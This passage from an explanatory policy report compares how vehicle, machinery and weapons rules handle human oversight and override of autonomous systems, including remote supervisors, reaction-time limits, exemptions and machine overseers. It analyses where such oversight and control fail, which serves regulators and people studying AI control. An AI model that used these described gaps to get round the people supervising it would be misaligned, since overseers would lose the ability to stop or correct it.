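Neither reading guarantees that the oversight works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans with an AI's help. They were free to reject its answers, but too much trust in the AI accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made when using it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* would allow more autonomy in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time. This requirement is sensible for a water plant where conditions change over hours, but it would effectively ban more autonomy in systems that act in milliseconds, because people can't intervene that quickly.

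### The UN rules for road vehicles

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who originally had to be a person. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical and traffic rules of the country it is in. Delegated oversight would similarly keep the requirement for an overseer but let a machine meet it.

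UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, is written for cars with a driver who can take over. The car must prompt the driver to resume control when it reaches its limits, and must stop by itself if the driver does not respond. The regulation requires that the driver be able to override the car with the steering wheel or pedals, but it allows the car to reduce or ignore an input that it detects would cause an imminent collision.

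The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems covers driverless vehicles as well. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case and an audited safety management system, and to monitor their vehicles after sale. Its central standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which a car can achieve with or without someone who could take over.

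Countries were still discussing how to measure this result shortly before the vote. On May 31, the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and could take national differences into account.

Regulation No. 157 includes a reference driver for cases in which another vehicle cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². At 100 km/h, such a driver needs about 90 metres to stop for a stationary lorry, while the monitor in the earlier Simplex example needed only about 60. If a lorry becomes visible at 80 metres, a car that hits it performs no worse than the reference driver, even though a machine could have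 stopped. A manufacturer who used this model alone could therefore meet the standard with a car that has avoidable crashes.

### Vehicles without manual controls in the United States

The United States does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if they do not. The standards don't forbid a car to drive with nobody at the wheel, but many of them describe hardware for a human driver. For instance, the brake standard for cars requires a foot control for the main brakes.

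Waymo's Jaguars meet requirements for manual controls because they have a steering wheel and a brake pedal, although nobody sits in the driver's seat. The rule does not require anyone who could use these controls. A car without pedals would have more difficulty complying, even if it drove more safely.

NHTSA can exempt such a vehicle. One legal ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. In 2020, the agency exempted Nuro's small, slow delivery vehicle, which carries no people, from requirements for mirrors, a windscreen and a reversing camera. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to revise several standards for automated vehicles without manual controls, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights.

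The cap limits how many people a bad decision can harm, and an exempted fleet could still produce useful evidence. If a manufacturer put 2,500 vehicles on the road at the start of each year and every vehicle drove 12 hours a day, they would accumulate about 33 million hours in two years. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths in that time would have a death rate of at most 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about a third of the human rate. But the agency has to decide on the exemption before the fleet has driven any of these hours, so it must rely on other evidence of equal safety.

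Some US states also require human involvement. California, for example, requires a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator, though the link is not in itself an override.

### Autonomous machinery that needs a supervisor

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is stricter about autonomous mobile machines such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles. Where relevant, they must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The supervisor must be able to stop and start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

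The regulation also requires that the function permit only those actions, and only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. Lawmakers were apparently worried about harmful interventions as well as a lack of intervention.

This supervisor does not have to watch all the time, so the machine still needs automatic protection. If the supervisor takes ten seconds to respond to an alert, a tractor travelling at 3 m/s covers 30 metres in that time, too far to save someone standing 15 metres ahead. The regulation allows for this by defining an autonomous mode as one in which the machine's essential safety functions work without permanent interaction with an operator. Manufacturers must provide both the automatic protection and a supervisor.

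The requirement is practical because a tractor can usually stop where it is. If the supervisor's screen goes blank, the farmer loses some working time.

### Autonomous weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that the design of such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons or require that an operator can always stop them. Commanders can exercise some of that judgment before activation, when they decide where, when and against what to use the weapon.

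Developers must show through realistic testing that an autonomous weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

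An override can exempt a weapon from the review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, if operators can intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Such attacks also leave the least time to intervene. A missile first detected 5 kilometres away and travelling at 300 m/s arrives in 17 seconds, and the defending weapon has to fire well before then. An operator may have a few seconds to notice that the supposed missile is a friendly aircraft. The exemption still has a rationale, because the crew can switch the weapon off when no attack is likely, and waiting for permission to fire could get them killed.

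MIL-STD-882E, the department's safety standard, determines how much work the developers of such software must do. The directive also requires named officials to take responsibility for accepting that the weapon will act without further approval.

### What can take the place of a person

The rules differ most clearly in what they accept when no person can intervene in time:

| Rule | Is a person able to stop the system required? | What the rule relies on otherwise |
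|---|---|---|
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03, draft guidance | At 3A, after an alert; not at 3B | An independent oversight system, according to the blog |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, as far as appropriate and proportionate | Disputed |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not in its central standard | Safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful driver |
| US federal vehicle standards | No, but many require manual controls | For exempted vehicles, equal overall safety |
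| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, where relevant | Nothing; the machine must not operate |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Prior human judgement, testing and senior approval |

Much of the difference between these rules comes from what happens when the system stops. EU lawmakers can require a supervisor for a tractor because stopping it causes little disruption and is usually safe. Road regulators can't expect a remote person to prevent a collision a second away, so they regulate how well the car drives. EASA regulates aircraft that must keep flying after the link fails, which makes an onboard substitute for human control attractive.

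A person required to oversee the system may fail to notice a problem, and a machine overseer may share the main system's faults. Requiring a result instead lets manufacturers choose the best design, but regulators then have to accept vehicles that haven't yet driven enough to prove they achieve it.

An override also reduces the scrutiny a system gets under several of these rules. EASA's existing guidance covers systems only up to Level 2, where a person can intervene in every action, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons from senior review if an operator can stop them. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep a nominal supervisor even if that person could rarely act in time. Regulators could remove this incentive by giving credit for an override only when the applicant has measured how often ordinary operators use it successfully during failures they did not expect. EASA takes a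 step toward this by asking whether the human role is realistic, but it doesn't set a success rate.
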